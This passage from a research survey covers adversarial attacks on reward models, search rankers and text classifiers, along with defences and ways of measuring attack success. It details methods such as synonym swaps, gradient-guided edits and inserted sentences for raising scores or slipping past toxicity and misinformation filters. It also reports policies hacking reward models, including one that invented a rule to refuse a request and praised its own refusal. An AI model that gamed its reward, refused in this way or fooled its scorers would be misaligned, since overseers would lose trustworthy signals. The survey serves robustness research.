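Readable errors are the more immediate problem, because a policy can find them easily and the penalty does little to stop it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using a learned scorer as the reward, with the penalty coefficient β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policy eventually hacked the reward at every setting. In another experiment, without the penalty, a policy learned to refuse a request, invent a rule that forbade it and praise its own refusal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model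 Overoptimization* likewise found that the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence.

Some reward models misjudge readable text even when no policy is searching for their errors. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit a reward model. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. In the "hedge stripping" category, one model did so in only 21.4% of pairs. Larger models were not consistently better.

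Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked answers often lie on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change in the answer changes the score a lot. They therefore penalise large gradients during training, which steers the policy towards flatter regions. This outperformed the usual penalty in their experiments, but it may not help if the reward model is wrong across a whole flat region.

### A reward model that helps find its own failures

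Adv-RM needs a second reward model and looks only for scores that are too high. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to find errors in both directions. Their method, REFORM, starts with a language model that people's preferences have already shaped, so its answers are probably good. At each step this model proposes its k most likely next tokens, and the method picks the token y that minimises

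R(x, answer so far + y) − α log π(y)

where π(y) is the token's probability and α sets how much fluency counts. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would favour unlikely tokens and is presumably a slip.) The result should be a good answer with a low score.

Pathmanathan and Huang find bad answers with high scores by training another language model on the same preferences in reverse and picking tokens that raise the reward. They keep a new answer only if it is good but scores below the original rejected answer, or bad but scores above the original preferred one.

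Pathmanathan and Huang created variants of the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests have the most influence on the reward model. Each pair can supply a good and a bad variant, so one dataset grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. They then retrained the reward model on the enlarged dataset.

In tests on padded, repetitive and misspelt answers and on answers with harmful words in capitals, the new model's accuracy fell less on average than the original model's, although it did slightly worse than the original with capitals. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset, a difference of three answers out of 512, and from 68.75% to 67.01% on another.

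REFORM depends on the language models still producing good answers when steered toward low reward scores, and bad answers when steered toward high ones. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check this, but not human judges. They also note that REFORM doesn't explain the failures it finds and can't find them all.

Other methods try to catch reward hacking during the policy's training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one model, the Hacker, learns to exploit the reward model. Another, the Auditor, learns to detect these exploits from the reward model's internal activity. The policy then receives a lower reward for any answer the Auditor flags.

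*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a language model groups of higher- and lower-scoring answers from training and asks it to list flaws that only the higher-scoring answers share, so that developers can penalise those flaws. The model may return an empty list, because penalising a real strength would make the reward worse.

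## Search rankers, and the same attacks on three kinds of scorer

A search engine gives each document a relevance score that estimates how well it answers the user's query. Users see only the resulting ranking, so someone promoting a product or a false story only needs their page to outscore competing pages.

Spammers used to raise a page's search ranking by stuffing it with keywords. Neural rankers use meaning as well as matching words, and researchers have found subtler ways to manipulate their scores. Reward models also rank texts by score, so the same attacks can be tried on both.

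### Retrievers and rerankers

*Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two stages of a typical neural search system. A retriever first picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents. It turns every document into a vector in advance, so at search time it only has to do the same for the query and find the closest document vectors. A reranker then reads the query together with each candidate and scores the pair. This is more accurate but too slow for a whole collection, so a reranker might score only 100 candidates. For the first stage, some systems use BM25, an older formula based on how often the query's words appear in a document.

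A page can fool the reranker only if the retriever passes it on. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *SentAttack* that systems that fetch documents for a chatbot often retrieve only 5 to 10, and that changing a few words seldom gets an unrelated page into that group. Their attack joins the page to a whole document that the system already returns for related searches, then replaces some words with synonyms.

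### Raising a document with synonyms

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PRADA*, introduced the word substitution ranking attack, in which the attacker replaces some of a document's words with synonyms so that it rises in the results for a particular query. In a document of M words, the attacker may change at most δM, where δ is a fixed share, and each new word must come from a set of synonyms for the old one. If f is the relevance score, q the query, d the document and d′ the altered version, the attacker wants

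f(q, d′) > f(q, d)

A slightly higher score may not be enough to move a document past the next one, so PRADA, the attack the paper proposes, counts as successful only if the document's rank improves.

PRADA uses the ranked list but not the scores. It gets the missing scores from a substitute model:

1. The attacker sends many search queries to the target and collects the ranked lists. A substitute model learns to score the top document in each list above the other 99.
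2. The substitute's scores show how far the attacker's document falls short of its rivals.
3. Gradients from the substitute identify the most influential words, up to 50 in a long document or 20 in a short passage, and suggest how to change them.
4. The attacker replaces these words one at a time. After each replacement, the attacker checks the target's real ranking and keeps the new word only if the document has risen.

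The shortfall in step 2 is

L = Σ max(0, 1 − s(d′) + s(r))

where s is the substitute's score and the sum runs over the rivals r. A rival stops counting once the attacked document leads it by a full point. If the document scores 4.5 and its two rivals score 3 and 5, the first rival adds nothing and the second adds 1.5.

Wu and colleagues attacked a BERT reranker on 200 queries, targeting nine documents per query from positions 11 to 100 in the ranking. They tested the attack on web documents averaging 1,129 words and on passages averaging 58 words.

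| Attack | Documents: success / words changed | Passages: success / words changed |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 96.7% / 4.0% | 91.4% / 7.8% |
| Insert the query's words repeatedly | 93.1% / 12.8% | 99.5% / 24.0% |
| Replace the opening with random words | 65.9% / 13.0% | 9.3% / 24.5% |

An attack counts as a success if it raises a document by even one place, so a success can mean very little. In the last row, random words at the start raised about two thirds of the long documents, though they can hardly make a document more relevant. In the paper's printed example, PRADA moved a page about Japan's government from position 60 to 35, both positions few users would look at, with changes such as "useful" to "helpful" and "constitutional" to "constitution".

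The substitute model also seems to matter less than the checks against the real ranking. PRADA still succeeded on 86.1% of documents when the researchers picked the words to replace at random, but success fell to 39.6% when they dropped both the synonym rule and the ranking checks. On a live search engine, those checks would be slow because the attacker would have to wait for the engine to index each new version of the page.

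PRADA's advantage over keyword stuffing is that people rarely notice it. Human judges thought 85% of its documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the stuffed documents. A spam detector at its strictest setting flagged 19.2% of PRADA's documents and 99.4% of the stuffed ones. PRADA changed the meaning somewhat, and its documents averaged 1.37 on a scale where 1 means partly consistent with the original and 2 means completely consistent.

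*One Word is Enough* (Karmakar, Saha and colleagues, 2026) raises a passage's rank by inserting a single word. The attack averages the vectors of the query's words, finds the word closest to that average and inserts it where it raises the score most. With full access to a BERT reranker, it raised 91.0% of passages on one set of queries, by an average of 13 places over all attempts. PRADA, given the same access, raised 96.7% by an average of 18 places, but changed 12.3% of the words. Passages between about positions 40 and 80 were the easiest to move. Because the inserted word is closely related to the query, a small rise may sometimes reflect a real gain in relevance.

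In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) warn that attacks guided by a substitute model weaken when the substitute differs from the target. They instead train a language model on inserted sentences, each paired with how far it moved a document in the target's rankings. The trained model can then write a new sentence for a document without querying the target again.

### A guarantee for the top of the list

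A defence that stops PRADA may fail against the next attack, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) look for a guarantee that covers every possible choice of synonyms in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. They concentrate on the top of the list because users click those results most. They cite click-through rates of 36.4% for the first search result, 12.5% for the second and 2.2% for the tenth.

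A ranker has certified top-K robustness for a query if no document below position K can enter the top K through synonym substitution, even if the attacker replaces every word. Checking every version of a document separately is impossible, since 50 words with five options each already give about 10³⁵ versions.

The paper's method, CertDR, changes the ranker to make the guarantee easier to prove. It creates 1,000 random versions of each document by replacing words with similar ones, then averages their relevance scores, which lie between 0 and 1. An attacker who replaces "film" with "movie" changes which random versions can occur, but the two words have many of the same substitutes, so most versions could have come from either text. This limits how far the average can move.

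For each word, let o be the smallest share of neighbours that it has in common with any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change n words, the document's average score can rise by at most

1 − o₁ × o₂ × … × o_n

The guarantee holds if the gap between the documents at positions K and K + 1 is larger than this limit for every document below K. Suppose the tenth document has an average score of 0.80 and the eleventh 0.55, a gap of 0.25. If each lower document has 20 replaceable words with an overlap of 99%, its score can rise by at most 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 0.18, so the top ten is safe. With 100 such words, the limit is 0.63, and the method can't guarantee the top ten.

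Long documents and close scores make certification difficult. CertDR certified a BERT ranker's first place for only 15.5% of document queries, its top ten for 3.0% and its top 20 for none. On short passages, it certified the top ten for 9.5% of queries.

The guarantee covers only synonym swaps from a fixed list, so an attacker can get around it by inserting a word or a sentence. It also assumes that the query stays the same, and it holds with 95% confidence because it relies on random samples. Averaging over altered documents also makes the ranking worse. The average score fell from 0.443 to 0.364 on a measure that gives 1 when the relevant document comes first, 1/2 when it comes second and 0 when it falls below tenth place.

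Wu and colleagues report that PRADA's success rate on documents fell from 96.7% without a defence to 40.0% with CertDR. But the lower figure includes only the queries with a certified top ten, which were six of 200 (3.0%). PRADA can still succeed on these because the guarantee doesn't prevent a document from rising from position 60 to 35.

*Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses adversarial training instead. The training adds a penalty when synonyms change the order of the documents, and a weight balances this penalty against ordinary ranking quality. This defence also prepares the ranker only for synonyms.

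### The same attacks on retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Tamber and colleagues tested whether a defence against one attack also helps against others. They used a retriever with about 110 million parameters, a reranker with 600 million and a reward model with 3 billion.

The attacks on the retriever and reranker started from three irrelevant passages for each of 97 queries, and the goal was to move each passage into first place. The attacks on the reward model started from three rejected answers to each of 100 prompts, and the goal was to make each one score higher than the preferred answer. The researchers chose only prompts on which every reward model they tested had ranked the preferred answer first before the attacks.

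They edited these texts in three ways:

- Rudimentary edits insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- Gradient-guided swaps use HotFlip, which estimates from the model's gradients which new token would raise the score most.
- Masked-model swaps hide a word and let a language model suggest what could fill the gap.

Only the gradient-guided swaps need access to the scorer's parameters. All three attacks use beam search, which develops several versions of a text at once. At each step, the search makes 16 new variants of each of 16 versions, scores all 256 and keeps the best 16, including up to 8 from the previous step. It stops when the text wins or after 512 steps. A full search can score 131,072 texts, compared with the average of 1,134 requests that TextFooler needed for a long film review.

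The attack's search doesn't have to preserve meaning, because the original text was bad. In one example, the query was whether caffeine is a narcotic, and the passage was about trees. The retriever ranked the passage first after 40 gradient-guided swaps, 113 masked-model swaps or 407 rudimentary edits, all in the second half of the passage. The rudimentary edits left mostly gibberish, while the masked-model version contained readable phrases about coffee and rats.

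### Training against the attacks

Tamber and colleagues then trained new versions of each scorer with different defences. For rudimentary edits, gradient-guided swaps and inserted sentences, they altered each training text once and added a penalty if its score rose:

penalty = w × max(0, s(altered) − s(original))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. Another defence, projected gradient descent (PGD), slightly shifts every token's vector in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to rank correctly despite the shift. A fifth method trains the model to give paraphrases similar scores, but it helped little, so the combined defence uses only the other four.

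The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after combined training. The numbers in brackets are average steps, with failed attacks counted as 512.

| Scorer | Training | Rudimentary edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Ordinary | 99.7% (63) | 100% (16) | 100% (34) | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 93.5% (163) | 100% (24) | 100% (44) | 10.4% |
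| Reranker | Ordinary | 94.2% (122) | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Combined | 80.8% (273) | 94.5% (151) | 92.4% (116) | 0.32% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Reward model | Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The training nearly eliminated successful sentence insertions against the reranker and the reward model. It also made rudimentary edits and gradient-guided swaps slower and, against the reward model, much less successful. But masked-model swaps still succeeded against the reward model 97% of the time, possibly in part because none of the four combined defences trains on such swaps.

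However, some of those successes may not be errors. One rejected answer explained how to build a program that generates racial slurs. After 195 masked-model swaps, it outscored a refusal, but by then it ended with a statement in broken English that such content was illegal. The edited answer was arguably better than the original, though still worse than the refusal. Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that a single masked-model swap can be a valid change that deserves a slightly higher score. They report no human ratings of the edited texts, so it is unclear how many of the 97% were real failures.

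The combined defence had little effect on accuracy. On standard tests, the average result rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the retriever and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for the reward model. This compares well with CertDR, which lowers ranking quality but offers a guarantee that adversarial training doesn't.

Combining methods was not always best. Strong training against gradient-guided swaps alone cut their success rate against the reward model to 42.0%, compared with 64.7% for the combined defence at medium strength. It also cut the success rate of masked-model attacks to 89.7%.

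A larger model isn't necessarily safer either. Among three public Skywork reward models, gradient-guided swaps succeeded 86.3% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 68.3% against the 3-billion model and 88.0% against the 8-billion model.

### Inserted sentences need their own defence

In the earlier *Illusions of Relevance* (2025), Tamber and Lin inserted random sentences into relevant passages and search queries into irrelevant ones. They tested the passages on retrievers and on language models, which rated relevance from 0 to 3. With one random sentence at the start of a relevant passage, GPT-4o still gave the top mark in 53.2% of cases. It gave at least 2 in 97.9%, which is less worrying because a 2 allows for an answer surrounded by extraneous material. Adding the query to an irrelevant passage almost never fooled GPT-4o but worked much better on retrievers. One retriever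 gave first place to 43.5% of passages made up of the query repeated three times followed by scrambled words.

In the later experiments, Tamber and colleagues created 200 versions of each good text, half by inserting a random sentence and half by having a language model blend one in. An attack counted as successful if the score rose at all. They also inserted the query into irrelevant passages, which then ranked first 4.31% of the time with the ordinary retriever and 3.08% with the ordinary reranker. Combined training lowered these rates to 1.28% and 0.03%.

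Training against swaps mostly didn't help the models resist inserted sentences. Training the reranker against rudimentary edits reduced the success of those edits from 94.2% to 75.6%, but the success of inserted sentences rose slightly, from 21.1% to 23.0%. Training the reranker on insertions didn't help it resist swaps either. It reduced the success of inserted sentences to 0.20%, but the success of gradient-guided swaps rose from 97.9% to 100%. The reward model was a partial exception, since training it on insertions lowered the success of rudimentary edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

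A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack exploit opposite faults. A swap attack makes small changes to a bad text that raise its score far too much, and training against it makes the scorer respond less to small changes. An inserted sentence leaves the good text intact, but the scorer should still lower the score. A scorer that has only learned to ignore small edits has not learned to do this, and the attack succeeds if the score rises even slightly. Essay graders showed both faults when they overreacted to three added words but ignored the loss of 40% of an essay.

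PGD also has this problem, since it moves the existing tokens' vectors but never adds text. PGD training at low and high strengths raised the success rate of inserted sentences against the reward model from 2.33% to about 4%, although training at medium strength lowered it slightly.

### How a small search makes a model look safe

Tamber and colleagues also attacked the retriever with a smaller search that used 8 versions, 8 variants of each and at most 128 steps. It can score up to 8,192 texts, a sixteenth of the larger budget. They compared the ordinary retriever with one that had strong training against rudimentary edits, which were also the attack used in the test.

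| Retriever | Success with the small search | Success with the large search |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.16% | 99.66% |
| Trained against rudimentary edits | 9.28% | 78.01% |

The training mostly made the attack slower. With the large search, the average number of steps rose from 63 to 263, so a limit of 128 steps would stop many attacks that would eventually succeed. A developer who ran only the small search might wrongly conclude that the training had almost solved the problem.

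The large budget isn't realistic for every attacker. A spammer can't ask a search engine to rank 131,072 versions of a page, though they could run the attack on a public model and hope the result transfers. For a reward model, 131,072 scores is a modest number. In Tamber and colleagues' training runs, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 prompts per batch, or 512 answers, so the reward model would give that many scores in 256 batches.

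The figures for inserted sentences measure the success of one random sentence, so an attacker who can try several has a better chance. At the hardened reranker's rate of 0.32%, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would have about a 27% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. The attempts probably aren't independent, because some passages are easier to attack than others.

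### Using the hardened reward models in training

A reward model that resists attacks should also produce a better policy. Tamber and colleagues tested this by training 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models using ordinary and hardened reward models. They tried two strengths of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Policies trained on the hardened reward models generally stayed closer to the starting model. This could simply mean they had learned less, so the researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash compare the 8-billion-parameter policies' answers to 1,774 prompts. With the weaker penalty, Gemini rated the policy trained on the medium-strength hardened model higher in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary model higher in 42.6%; the rest were ties. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically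 significant but small, at 0.07 and 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

Tamber and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking. Higher accuracy could also explain the result, since the hardened reward model averaged 67.8% on standard tests, compared with 66.9% for the ordinary one. But a version with stronger adversarial training averaged only 67.1% and produced a policy about as good, which suggests accuracy isn't the whole explanation. Only another language model judged the policies, and it may share some of the reward models' faults.

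## How attack success is measured

Papers on attacking text classifiers mostly report the same few figures. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) reports a typical set: the attack success rate, the average number of queries, the share of words changed, the similarity of the original and altered texts according to a sentence encoder, and the change in perplexity, a proxy for fluency.

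Many papers give the classifier's accuracy after the attack instead of the success rate. If the attack targets only texts that the classifier got right, one figure follows from the other:

accuracy after attack = accuracy before × (1 − success rate)

TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%, a success rate of 85% on the reviews BERT had classified correctly. Accuracy after an attack also counts the classifier's mistakes on unaltered text, so a mediocre classifier can look fragile even if attacks on it rarely succeed.

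| Measure for a classifier | What it leaves out | Counterpart for a scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Whether the altered text still deserves its old label | Share of texts whose score crosses a threshold, moves by a set amount or passes a reference text |
| Accuracy after attack | How many mistakes the attack caused | Mean shift in score, or mean places gained in a ranking |
| Share of words changed | Which words changed: a single "not" can reverse a text | Edits needed to move the score by a set amount |
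| Semantic similarity | Small edits that change the right answer | The same, plus how far the correct score has moved |
| Fluency | Whether the text still means the same | The same, unless fluency is part of what the scorer marks |
| Queries | Computing time and human effort | Queries needed for a given shift |

The figures for edits and similarity often cover only successful attacks. An attack that stops early on difficult texts can therefore appear to change texts less than one that keeps editing them.

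The mean shift in score reflects the size of the changes an attack causes, which a success rate discards. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, reports how far the edits move a paper's review scores. But a mean doesn't show how the shift is spread across the texts, and one or two large changes can produce most of it.

### Ten comments and eight success rates

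Suppose an attacker disguises the insults in ten abusive comments, and a toxicity filter scores each comment before and after:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| After | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The mean score falls from 0.823 to 0.658, a shift of 0.165. Comment F alone accounts for a third of the total fall. The success rate can be almost anything:

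| Definition of success | Comments that meet it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score falls at all | All except J | 90% |
| Comment drops at least one place in the moderators' queue | All except E and J | 80% |
| Comment drops below a milder one that scores 0.75 | B, D, F and G, out of seven that started above it | 57% |
| Score crosses a threshold of 0.7 | D, F, G and H, out of eight that started above it | 50% |
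| Logit falls by at least 1 | A, B, D and F | 40% |
| Score falls by at least 0.2 | B, D and F | 30% |
| Score crosses a threshold of 0.5 | F and I | 20% |
| Score falls by at least 0.5 | F | 10% |

The success rate also depends on which texts are counted. Three comments scored below the milder threshold before the attack, and counting them by mistake would raise the success rate from 57% to 70%. When the fall is measured on the logit scale, comment A's drop from 0.99 to 0.97 counts as a success, but comment G's drop from 0.81 to 0.62 does not.

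The queue figure assumes that only one of the ten authors uses the trick at a time, in which case that author's comment drops 1.8 places on average. If all ten use it, the average change in rank is zero, because a comment can drop only if another rises.

### The four kinds of constraint

None of these definitions requires the altered comments to still be abusive. Attacks need separate constraints for that, which Morris and colleagues illustrate with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the one on grammar. Scattering digits and symbols through the words breaks the constraint on overlap, which limits how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but may arouse suspicion because Shakespeare never wrote "gonna".

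An attacker may not need all four. People who download a pirated document know that someone has altered it to get past a filter, and they don't mind as long as they can still read it.

Morris and colleagues tested whether two well-known attacks met their stated constraints. Ten people rated each altered text from 1 to 5 for how much they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both below 4, which meant "agree". The wording of the question matters because people tend to call two sentences "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ.

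The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. When people saw a mixture of original and altered film reviews, they told them apart correctly 69.2% of the time. They judged 57% of TextFooler's reviews and 19% of the originals to be altered.

The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, because people generally agreed that the meaning was preserved at those thresholds. It also rejected any text with new grammar errors. The average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18, but the success rate across five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%.

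The limit on word similarity caused most of the fall in success rate. On short film reviews, the strict attack succeeded 10.6% of the time. Its success rate rose to 52.9% without the word-similarity limit, 28.7% without the sentence-similarity limit, and 11.6% without the grammar check.

Thresholds strict enough to raise the average rating to 4 also reject many substitutions that people would have accepted, so the strict attack probably misses some valid examples. Its low success rates therefore don't mean that nearly all of TextFooler's original successes were invalid.

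### Better search or looser rules?

TextFooler had a higher published success rate than the genetic attack, which made its search method look better. But it also had looser constraints. To separate the two explanations, Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on the same film reviews under the same rules:

| Constraints | TextFooler's search: success / queries | Genetic search: success / queries |
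|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's own | 91.1% / 77 | 95.0% / 3,226 |
| Strict | 10.6% / 27 | 12.0% / 4,432 |

The genetic search succeeded slightly more often in both cases but needed more than 40 times as many queries. Success rates differed by less than 4 percentage points between search methods, compared with more than 80 between sets of constraints. TextFooler's apparent advantage therefore came from its looser constraints.

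Yoo and colleagues extended the comparison to more search methods and three sources of replacement words, each with its own constraints. Against BERT on short film reviews, success ranged from 17.0% to 21.8% with replacements from word vectors, and from 53.4% to 65.8% with WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. Even a WordNet attack that replaced words in random order succeeded more often than the best search with word vectors. The search method mattered much more with the third source, HowNet, where success ranged from 48.8% to 82.4%.

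In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note that many published attacks differ in only one component. They therefore classify the components instead of the attacks, which makes it easier to see where an improvement came from.

The constraints can also be much weaker than they look. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 word replacements made by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet. Only about 20% were synonyms of the original word in the sense used in the sentence, and 75% were synonyms of a different sense. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", for example, WordNet offers "commend", which fits, but also "urge", which matches a different sense.

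Chiang and Lee also tested LanguageTool by putting verbs into the wrong form. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per sentence, and the checker found an average of 0.97 errors. This casts doubt on the finding that the strict version of TextFooler introduced no grammar errors, which was measured with LanguageTool. The attack had already used the same checker to reject candidates, so any errors left in its output were ones the checker missed. Requiring a high minimum word similarity makes this worse, because word vectors often place another form of the same word closer to the original than a true synonym.

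### What readers make of altered texts

A much larger human study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covered nine word-replacement attacks. Its 378 participants answered questions about more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. They gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points of the 28% error rate on altered texts.

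Readers gave the correct label to only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and CLARE, two attacks that take their new words from a language model. This is close to the accuracy expected from guessing. For TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, not significantly below readers' accuracy on the original texts.

TextFooler's texts usually kept their label, although the raters in the earlier study doubted that they had kept their meaning. Keeping the label may be enough when the target is a two-class classifier. Attacks on scorers must also preserve meaning, because a review that changes from enthusiastic to lukewarm is still positive but deserves a lower score.

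Readers suspected computer alteration in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right about 69% of the time, almost the same rate as in the study by Morris and colleagues. When told how many words had changed, they correctly identified 52% of the changed words.

The study's findings on grammar are less reliable. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found more grammar errors in texts they believed a human had written, and fewer in texts with more altered words. But the question was whether a text followed the rules of grammar, and the researchers may have counted "yes" as reporting an error. Reversing the answers would reverse both of these odd results. A separate question avoided this ambiguity by showing the original and altered texts together. People thought that 40.6% of the altered texts contained new errors, while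 LanguageTool found errors of any kind in only 17.7%.

Suspicion can also be rated on a scale. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) had people rate film reviews from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). The original reviews averaged 2.05 and the altered ones 2.42. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 2.24, and those altered by BAE averaged 2.68, the highest of the attacks.

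Turning these ratings into percentages creates the same problem as turning toxicity scores into successes:

| Ratings that count as "suspicious" | Altered texts | Originals |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 27% | 17% |
| 2 to 5 | 71% | 61% |

Tonni and colleagues consider the 71% closer to the result of the 2023 study. But the results for the original texts differ greatly, since readers in the 2023 study suspected only 21% of them. Whichever ratings count as suspicious, the gap between altered and original texts is 10 percentage points in this study, compared with 39 in the earlier one. The earlier gap may have been larger because that questionnaire asked about grammar and clarity first, which could have made people read more critically.

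People also disagreed with each other. Of 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 received the same rating from all three. Measures of similarity to the original text barely predicted suspicion, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.02.

Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with the actual ratings. They then added the model to TextFooler as a constraint. In a small test with 23 pairs of texts, people chose the constrained version as the human-written one more often in 18 pairs. The test used cases where TextFooler's text looked especially suspicious, so the typical benefit is probably smaller.

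### Combining the measures in one score

An attack that changes many labels but damages the text is hard to compare with one that changes fewer labels and does less damage. The usual solution is to set a minimum similarity between the original and altered texts, then compare success rates. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, object that the minimum is hard to choose. Nobody knows, for instance, how many words of a news article can change before it loses its credibility.

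Their benchmark, BODEGA, tests filters for misinformation. It scores each altered text by multiplying three numbers:

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity is the BLEURT score of the altered text against the original. Character similarity is 1 − d / n, where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one text into the other and n is the length of the longer text. If two character edits change the label of a 100-character text and the BLEURT score is 0.70, the overall score is 1 × 0.70 × 0.98, or about 0.69.

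An attack's overall result is the average over all texts, with failures counted as zero. For news articles, averaged over four classifiers, some of the results were:

| Attack | BODEGA score | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 0.61 | 0.97 | 589 |
| PWWS | 0.37 | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 2,052 |
| DeepWordBug (changes characters) | 0.25 | 33% | 0.78 | 1.00 | 391 |
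| SCPN (paraphrases sentences) | 0.00 | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 12 |

BAE and PWWS have nearly the same composite score, but PWWS changes more labels, distorts the meaning more and uses over three times as many queries. An attacker with a limited number of queries would prefer BAE, but the composite score does not reflect this because it leaves out the number of queries.

Character similarity also favors small edits. A perfect paraphrase can share few characters with the original and therefore get a low score. SCPN's paraphrases were far from perfect, as their low semantic similarity shows, but even a better paraphrasing attack would be at a disadvantage.

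The confusion term makes the formula unsuitable for scorers. With a threshold of 0.5, comment I in the invented example gets full credit for a score drop from 0.56 to 0.48, while B gets none for a larger drop from 0.98 to 0.74. Replacing the confusion term with the size of the score change would fix this, but the result would then depend on the scorer's scale.

The similarity terms can also fail. BLEURT once gave high scores to irrelevant hotel reviews. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring altered texts from each of four tasks, all from one attack on a fairly weak classifier. The original label still applied to 82.5% of them. The failures included 8 of the 20 rumour texts and 5 of the 20 fact-checking texts. In one fact-checking text, the attack changed a film's year from 1986 to 1987. The score was high because only one character differed, but the change made the claim false,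 so the original label no longer applied.

*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares BODEGA scores with human ratings of 600 pairs of texts from six teams in a competition. The team that replaced letters with lookalikes came last by BODEGA score, but people rated its texts highly for keeping their meaning. Lookalike letters may interfere with BLEURT more than with human reading. However, the raters saw only successful attacks, so a low success rate would have lowered the team's BODEGA score without affecting its human rating.

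Reporting the parts of a score as well as their product avoids much of this confusion. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), which uses BODEGA to assess texts rewritten by language models, notes that the three parts can also be read separately.

### Language models as checkers

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a language model to check whether an altered text has kept its meaning. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check film reviews altered by five hard-label attacks. It labelled 91.5% of the original reviews correctly, but its labels matched the originals for only 61% to 66% of the altered reviews. It rated between 28% and 38% of the altered reviews as fluent. If an attack succeeds 90% of the time and only 61% of its successes keep their original label, its valid success rate is about 55%.

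Attacks can also fool GPT-4o. When its label changes, the text may have lost its original meaning, or the altered words may have misled GPT-4o as they misled the target model. Human ratings of a sample would help distinguish these cases.

A text can also pass a meaning check simply because it has barely changed. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that rewrites text while preserving its meaning, therefore reports edit distance alongside scores from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The model scored 313 pairs of texts, three times each. It gave low scores to deliberate misspellings, even though the paper says a reader would recover the same meaning. A check like this could wrongly reject many of the disguised insults that fool toxicity filters.

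Checking an attack on a language-model judge is even harder, because style can affect the mark an answer deserves. In *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026), the attack changes an answer's style to raise its mark, and GPT-5 rates how well each type of edit preserves the meaning, from −1 to 1. Edits to sentiment averaged 0.887 and appeals to authority averaged 0.717, both lower than structural changes. These ratings don't measure whether the edits made the answer better or worse. A clearer version of a muddled answer could have exactly the same meaning and still deserve a higher mark.
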